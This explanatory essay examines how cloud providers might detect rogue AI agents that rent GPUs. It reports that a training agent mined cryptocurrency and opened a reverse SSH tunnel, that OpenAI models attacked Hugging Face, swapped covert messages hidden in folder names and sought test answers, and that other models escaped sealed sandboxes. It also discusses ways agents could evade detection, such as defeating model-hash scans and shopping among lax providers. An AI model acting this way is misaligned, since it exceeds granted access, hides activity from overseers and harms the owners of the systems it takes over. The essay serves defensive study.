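People committed all of these thefts. *Let It Flow*, a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an AI agent that started mining cryptocurrency although nobody had asked it to. The agent, ROME, is a language model that the team was training to write software and use the command line.

Part of the training used reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task by running commands in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. A program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and has controls on each one's network access.

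According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected a break-in or a mistake in the network settings that was letting traffic out. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the model's logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

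The logs are stronger evidence than the matching times. If 10,000 agents are working at once, some of them are running code at almost any moment, so nearly every alert will coincide with one of them. The match is convincing only if the team can trace each alert to one sandbox. If it can, and the agent in each sandbox runs code 5% of the time, the probability that ten alerts would all coincide with running code by chance is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The team doesn't report how many alerts there were or how precisely it could trace them.

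The team found two of the agent's actions especially serious. The agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training, which took computing away from training and made it more expensive. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Firewalls usually block incoming connections from the internet but allow many outgoing ones. In a reverse tunnel, a machine inside the firewall makes the outgoing connection, and a computer outside can then send commands back through it.

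### What the team knew about the agent's motives

The team reports that the tasks didn't ask for or require mining or a tunnel, and it calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. Some news coverage presented the agent as an AI that wanted money or was trying to break free, but the team doesn't make either claim.

That phrase leaves the cause unclear. An instrumental action is a means to another goal, such as earning money to pay for a trip, while a side effect isn't a means to anything. If the mining was instrumental, it presumably helped the agent score higher on its tasks, but the team doesn't explain how. The agent could also have been copying commands from its training data, which included a great deal of code and many records of command-line sessions.

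The team's account also leaves out facts that would help to separate these explanations. It doesn't name the coin, the pool or the wallet, say how much the agent mined or for how long, or identify the computer at the other end of the tunnel. A wallet that belonged to a known criminal group would suggest that the agent had installed a software package with a hidden miner in it. The logs could look much the same in that case, because the agent would still have started the installation. The team had the full logs and may well have ruled this out, but it didn't publish the commands.

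How the team found the mining is much clearer than why it happened. The training servers' GPUs were supposed to be busy, so heavy use wouldn't have looked odd. The first alerts came from network traffic that matched a known malicious pattern. If the agent had used the same GPUs to run a second language model instead, there would have been no mining traffic for the firewall to report, though the firewall might still have caught the agent probing the internal network.

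The provider's firewall could show that something on the training servers was behaving badly, but the customer's team needed its own training logs to identify the agent as the cause.

### An agent that criminals told to mine

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent that, unlike the earlier one, had been instructed to mine. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that Symantec found it with a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a vulnerable system and records what attackers do to it. The decoy posed as an AI model that its owner had left open to the internet.

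The criminals' software had no model of its own, so it searched for models that strangers had left unprotected and used them to plan its attacks. The owners of those models paid for the computing. When the software found the decoy, it sent the agent's complete working instructions for the supposed model to carry out, and Symantec kept a copy.

The instructions told the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and quietly install mining programs. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request described about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet and controlling a botnet (a group of hijacked computers). It also contained text meant to stop the model from refusing. A day later, a request from a different address directed the decoy to a script that installed XMRig and seemed written for camera servers.

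People had therefore chosen the goal, written the instructions and supplied the tools, leaving the model to decide on the individual steps. ROME's developers had given it no such goal. Symantec's evidence shows only what the criminals intended. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions or run the script, so we can't tell from this case how many computers the agent took over or how much it mined.

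The agent was easy to expose because it relied on stolen models. Each time it used one, it had to send its plans to a stranger's computer, which could be a trap. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period, mostly from people or programs looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys. An agent that rented a GPU and ran its own copy of an open-weight model would have no reason to contact such a decoy.

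Google's September report describes another case in which people delegated an attack to agents. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker broke into an organization's cloud environment and set up a group of agents there that collected thousands of passwords and keys in less than six hours. The agents fixed their own technical problems and switched between internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate to the systems that received it.

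### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI revealed days later that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The models had been active on the internet for several days before OpenAI realized.

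Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the attack publicly, although the newsletter doesn't say which company noticed it first or how Hugging Face found the intruder. OpenAI was running the models and could in principle have seen what they were doing from the start.

The news prompted Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar. It found that several had reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed and had broken into three organizations, beginning as early as April. Anthropic apparently learned of this about three months later, and only because it went back to look.

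### What exposed each case

Traffic that resembled mining led to the discovery of ROME, and its developers identified it from their logs. Davies found out from a bill. Staff at the Singapore company found keys and a machine they hadn't ordered. Hugging Face detected an attack on its own systems. Symantec caught the criminals' agent with a decoy because it tried to use a model without permission, though there was no real victim.

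ROME is the closest of these to an agent that rents its own computing. It ran on machines its developers were entitled to use, and nobody had broken in. But the developers were the customer, not ROME. They knew what the GPUs were for, received the firewall's alerts and had records of the agent's commands. An agent with its own account would receive the alerts and control any logs.

None of the thieves or agents was a paying customer. Each used computing that belonged to someone else. In the cases where we know who discovered this, it was usually the owner or someone working for the owner.

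## Which signals would reveal an AI agent that pays its bills

In those cases, the owners noticed someone else using their computing. An agent that pays its bills would be the only user of its own account, so nobody would find a strange login or an unexpected charge. Someone outside the account would have to notice the agent, most likely the cloud provider.

Nobody has publicly documented such an agent. AI agents have already broken into other organizations' systems and broken out of the environments meant to contain them, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes a full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps near. An agent could also end up without an accountable owner if the person who set it up lost interest and left it running on a funded account.

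### An agent with eight GPUs

Suppose the agent rents a machine with eight H100 GPUs, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. It downloads an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters fill 400 gigabytes and leave the rest for the text the model is processing. The agent runs the model day and night and pays every bill on time.

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour, the eight-GPU machine costs $24 an hour, $576 a day and $17,280 for a 30-day month. Prices differ between providers and change often, so the monthly bill could easily be $11,520 (at $2 an hour) or $28,800 (at $5). A large provider would welcome a customer of this size and would have no reason to find the spending unusual.

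### What happens to each mining signal

None of the main signals that exposed miners would work as well on this agent.

| Signal | For the paying agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to a mining pool | Vanishes | Running a model requires no pool |
| Known program in memory | Vanishes, unless the model is stolen | Many companies run the same software |
| High, steady load | Weakens | The provider can measure it, but many customers have it |
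| Jump in spending | Weakens | The bill jumps only if the agent expands |
| Unpaid balance | Vanishes while the money lasts | The agent pays |
| Victim's complaint | Weakens | The rental has no victim, but the agent's other activities might |
| Breach of terms | Weakens | Inference breaks no rule, but a false identity does |

The agent would still need the network to reach websites, send messages and pay bills. But other customers contact the same kinds of destinations, and agents don't need any common service that defenders could list the way they list mining pools.

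Several agents might, however, create a shared meeting place. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents inside OpenAI left messages for each other on a server meant for downloading software packages. If rogue agents set up a similar meeting place on the open internet and someone found it, providers could look for customers who had contacted it, much as they can with a mining relay.

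Nanos and colleagues saw on one provider's monitoring system that many customers' GPUs were idle, so a machine that was always busy might stand out there. But the provider would have little reason to object to a customer who used the machine fully.

Spending would reveal more if the agent grew. If it copied itself onto nine more machines, its daily bill would rise from $576 to $5,760. It would probably also have to request a higher quota, and an employee of the provider might ask why. A successful start-up would show the same jump in spending, make the same request and give much the same explanation. An agent that stayed on one machine would not face the question again after its first order.

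The agent could also run out of money. With $50,000 and no income, it could pay for about 87 days. The provider would then send reminders and eventually suspend the account, as AWS did with Ho, but it might never learn that the customer was an AI agent rather than a small company.

The rule against false customer details might not apply if a real person knowingly opened the account for the agent, because the details could then be accurate.

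### Finding 20 agents among 120,000 customers

Paying agents would probably be very rare, which is another problem for the weakened signals. Assumed numbers, first for miners, show how much this rarity matters.

Suppose a provider has 200,000 customers, of whom 200 are miners. A test that catches 95% of miners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 190 miners and about 200 innocent customers, so nearly half the flags would be correct. At a false-positive rate of 3%, roughly what Rahman and Tajdari reported for their training detector, the test would flag about 6,000 innocent customers, and only about one flag in 33 would be correct.

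The provider could follow up on all 390 flags from the better test by checking each machine for a mining program or sending a greeting to the server that the machine kept contacting. Where the provider's terms ban mining, confirming that a machine is mining is enough to suspend the account.

Now suppose that 120,000 of the 200,000 customers run inference, and that 20 of those are paying agents. The chance that a randomly chosen customer is an agent is 1 in 10,000. A perfect inference detector would rule out the 80,000 customers who do other work, but this would raise the chance for each remaining customer only to 1 in 6,000. The provider would still have to find 20 agents among 120,000 customers.

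The mining test distinguishes its targets from other customers much better than the inference detector does. It flags 95% of miners and 0.1% of other customers, so a flag multiplies the odds that a customer is a miner by 950. The inference detector flags every agent but also 60% of other customers, so a flag multiplies the odds that a customer is an agent by only about 1.7. Those odds would have to be multiplied by about 10,000 for the customer to be as likely as not to be an agent.

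The provider could review all 120,000 inference customers by hand. At half an hour each, that would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time for a year. The reviewers would also need a way to recognize an agent. Even reading the machine's memory might not be enough, because it wouldn't show whether a person or company was responsible for the agent.

Combining several weak signs could work better than relying on one. Suppose all 20 agents have accounts less than six months old, run day and night, prepay in cryptocurrency and have never spoken to the provider's staff. Suppose also that, of the 120,000 ordinary inference customers, 20% have accounts that new, 30% run day and night, 2% prepay in cryptocurrency and 50% have never spoken to staff. If these traits are unrelated to each other, about 72 ordinary customers have all four (120,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5). The provider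 would have a list of about 92 accounts, 20 of them agents, which a small team could investigate in a week or two.

In practice, the traits would probably overlap. Of the 2,400 ordinary customers who prepay in cryptocurrency, perhaps half are new, 60% of those run day and night, and 80% of those have never spoken to anyone. That leaves 576 ordinary customers, so about 3% of the accounts on the list would belong to agents. The agents could also pay by card. If the provider dropped the cryptocurrency trait and the other traits kept their original percentages, the list would contain 3,600 ordinary customers and the same 20 agents.

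A more basic difficulty is choosing which traits to look for. Providers learned what miners look like by catching thousands of them, but they have no confirmed cases of AI agents that pay their bills, so any initial profile would be a guess.

### How the agent might expose itself

The provider wouldn't have to search every account if something drew its attention to the agent's. The agent has to do several things that could draw attention, starting with getting money.

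At $24 an hour, the agent needs a substantial income. According to the Center for AI Safety, one model tried to access money without permission in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed after the Hugging Face attack. If an agent paid its bills with stolen money, there would be a victim after all, and the victim's bank could trace the payment to the provider. The provider could then find the account.

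Earning money honestly would also bring the agent into contact with people. If it sold a service at $60 a month, it would need 288 subscribers to cover the rent. Some would ask for refunds or want to know who they were dealing with, and the company handling their payments would ask for a name and a bank account. An agent that had one wealthy client or started with a large sum would face fewer questions.

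Complaints about spam, fraud or hacking are more useful still. The recipient of an unwanted message or connection can often see the internet address it came from and look up which provider owns that address. The provider's records then show which customer was using it at the time, so a complaint leads to one account and avoids the base-rate problem. Agents have already been contacting strangers. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) mentions AI agents that were emailing researchers. But an agent whose work bothered nobody would not prompt any complaints.

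Agents also make mistakes. According to Nanos and colleagues, OpenAI's agents began using the package server as a message board on 12 May 2026. They went undiscovered until 4 July, when they used it so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI repaired the server and deleted the messages. Four days later, the agents were exchanging messages again, this time hidden in folder names. OpenAI detected their wider activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own systems.

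The timeline is encouraging in one respect, because agents capable of a sophisticated attack still exposed themselves by overloading a server. But they went unnoticed for more than seven weeks inside the company running them, and other people needed the server they overloaded. If the paying agent overloaded its own eight GPUs, it would slow down only its own work.

The developer can also see things that a cloud provider can't. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* reports that OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models. If no person clears a severe alert within 30 minutes, the system shuts the activity down. This kind of monitoring wouldn't cover an agent running its own copy of an open-weight model.

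If an agent made copies of itself, finding one could help the provider find others. The agent might set up each machine with the same script, register every account through the same email domain and pay from the same source. PurpleUrchin's accounts had similar overlaps. The provider could search for accounts with the same script or payment details as the known copy, and a match would be far stronger evidence than a steady inference workload. Someone would still have to find the first copy another way.

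### Matching a stolen model in memory

Memory scans could work again if the agent ran a stolen model instead of an open-weight one. A developer that keeps its model private could give cloud providers hashes of the model's parameters, and the providers could scan memory for matches, as Google does for XMRig. No ordinary customer should have these parameters, so a match would be strong evidence of theft, and there would be almost no false alarms.

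A 400-gigabyte model would fill about 98 million memory pages of 4,096 bytes. The provider wouldn't need to store a hash for every page, since even a few hundred matches could hardly happen by chance. The developer could share the hashes without revealing the model, because nobody can recover a page of parameters from its hash.

The method could miss a model, however, because a model's parameters, unlike a mining program, mostly sit in the GPU's own memory, which Google doesn't mention scanning. The parameters usually pass through main memory when the model loads. At one gigabyte a second, loading 400 gigabytes takes a little under seven minutes, so a scan every half hour would have about a 22% chance of coinciding with it. The operating system may keep a copy of the file in spare main memory afterwards, where later scans could find it. But if it doesn't, and the agent loads the model once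 and runs it for months, the provider may have only that one chance to detect the parameters.

Changing the parameters enough to defeat the hashes is also easy:

- Adding 100 bytes to the start of the file shifts the contents of every page, so none of the old hashes match.
- Rounding the parameters to fewer digits, which people often do to save memory, changes the stored data throughout the model and usually has only a small effect on its answers.
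- Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, moves the numbers around but leaves the model's calculations essentially the same.

None of these changes would noticeably slow the model down, whereas disguising a training run can cut its speed by more than half. The provider could use a more tolerant comparison, such as checking whether each layer contains roughly the same values in any order. That would require reading much more of every customer's model, including models that are valuable trade secrets, and deciding how close a match should trigger an alert. Two companies that had legally adapted the same open-weight model might have versions similar enough to cause a false alarm.

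An agent could also rent a whole physical machine, which has no hypervisor for the provider to scan from. Nanos and colleagues report that the leading AI developers generally rent machines this way and give the provider only limited access.

Finally, the developer would have to know that its model had been stolen, or share hashes of every model in advance. According to MindStudio, after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI encrypted the parameters of the internal model involved and cut off even its own researchers' access. Preparing a list of hashes would be a small extra step, and worth doing because it could catch a thief who ran an unchanged copy of the file. It would not help with the agent in this example, because anyone may download that agent's model and a match would only identify another customer who had done so.

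The agent's instructions might be a better target for a scanner. Programs that run agents usually keep the instructions as readable text in main memory before passing them to the GPU. Symantec's decoy captured a criminal agent's complete instructions, and a scanner could search for distinctive sentences from them. Google's detectors for malicious skills already do something similar. However, the agent could rewrite its instructions, and defenders would again need to obtain a first copy before they could search for others.

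### Identity checks, declarations and shared reports

A provider could directly check who is responsible for an account, since that is the important difference. In the United States, a 2021 executive order directed the Department of Commerce to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Because the proposal dealt with foreign customers, an agent that successfully posed as an American business would have avoided most of its requirements.

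Identity checks would hinder an agent that had only an invented name. They would be less effective against an agent that used real documents, such as those Ho used to pass AWS's checks. An agent could also pay someone to open an account or register a company, but investigators could then question that person if they had a reason to start investigating.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a newer American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the House of Representatives. Lieu said it addressed the problem of an advanced model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. A power to shut down such a model is useful only once someone knows where it is running.

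Providers could also ask customers who is responsible for the work and how to reach that person. This would be more useful than asking what customers plan to run, because it would give the provider a specific claim to check, for example by calling the person named.

A provider could check some of a customer's claims against the machine's activity. Nanos and colleagues found that one provider's monitoring system recorded how many requests customers' models received and how quickly the models began to answer. Suppose a customer says its chatbot serves 10,000 people a day. If each person sends five messages, the model should receive about 50,000 requests, so a count of 3,000 would be a reason to ask questions. But an agent that knew about the check could describe itself as a small research company, for which 3,000 requests would be normal.

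Providers could also share details of accounts they had closed, such as the email domain, the payment source and hashes of the set-up scripts. Without this, an agent that loses its account with one provider can take the same identity and payment method to the next. Informal sharing didn't stop miners on free services, where PurpleUrchin could open thousands of accounts at almost no cost. But an agent that rents expensive GPUs would face closer checks on each new identity.

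Shared reports would also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly suspends a customer, that customer can currently move to another. If all providers acted on the same report, the customer might be unable to rent a server anywhere. Providers would need to separate confirmed fraud from suspicion and give customers a way to appeal. Steady inference by a new customer shouldn't be enough to justify a report.

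### What closer monitoring would cost other customers

Each of these measures collects information about thousands of innocent customers for every agent it might find. Even measurements that contain no text or code can be sensitive. Nanos and colleagues saw the request counts by accident. Their account with the provider was meant to show data from their own machines, but its access key could retrieve measurements and logs from every customer.

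Those customers included banks, telecommunications companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data showed how busy their GPUs were, the names of some of their projects and, for customers that resold computing, who their own customers were. A competitor could use such data to estimate how popular a company's AI product was or to notice that the company had started a large project. The researchers reported the problem, and the provider fixed it.

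Identity documents would be even more attractive to thieves. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list recent breaches at Lightning AI and Fireworks, two companies that host AI work. The Fireworks breach also affected customers including Uber and Notion. They add that the security company Dragos found AI providers keeping customers' data despite promising not to. If a rule made every small provider collect passports, companies like these would be storing them.

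A provider could limit the harm by keeping GPU readings for a short time, storing only a summary, and asking for more information only after a complaint or a contradiction. It would have to accept that some agents would go unnoticed. Under the assumed numbers, the alternative is to investigate 6,000 customers for each agent, which most providers' customers would reasonably refuse.

### Moving to a less careful provider

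If Amazon, Google and Microsoft run strict checks, the agent might go to one of the many smaller companies, often called neoclouds, that specialize in renting out GPUs. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 GPU cloud providers and rated 84, which together accounted for about 95% of the market by volume. The other 125 shared about 5%, but even a very small company could supply an agent that needs eight GPUs.

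If each provider's identity check independently stopped 95% of false applications, an agent that applied to 20 providers would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once, and one that applied to all 84 rated providers would have about a 99% chance. In practice the results wouldn't be fully independent, because a badly forged passport might fail everywhere. Sharing reports would help here too, since the tenth provider an agent tried could learn from the first nine.

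Small providers may have less reason to turn a customer away. *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Musk's forecast that some of these companies will fail. A provider struggling to repay its loans will presumably be reluctant to refuse a customer paying $17,280 a month over a vague suspicion. A legal requirement would help because it would also apply to the provider's competitors, at least within one country.

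Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in a short post after the Hugging Face attack that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity, according to MindStudio. He predicted that the next successful group of rogue agents will attempt to seize a neocloud's machines and use them to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help.

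Good evidence supports the first part of the warning. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 groups of machines from 25 providers between April and July 2026 and found many basic mistakes. At one provider, whose software was more than two years out of date, they used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run commands on another's machines. The providers had lent them the machines for a published rating, so the sample wasn't random, and companies that avoided the tests could well be worse.

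The prediction about agents is less certain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, not for more computing. ROME did take GPUs, but it used them to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do, rather than to copy itself. These cases show that agents can break into systems and misuse computing, and Sutskever expects a future agent to do both.

Sutskever was describing agents that break in, which would produce many of the signals that a paying agent avoids. The provider would have GPUs it couldn't account for, or a customer would find that someone else was using its machines. An agent could also rent a single GPU for $72 a day, pay on time, and use its position inside the provider's network to break into other customers' machines. Its own account would look normal, so the first sign of trouble would probably come from one of those customers.

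This complicates the case for identity checks. If agents couldn't rent GPUs under a false name, they would have more reason to break in, and the providers with the weakest security would be the easiest targets. Those providers would need to properly isolate customers' machines from one another when they began checking identities.
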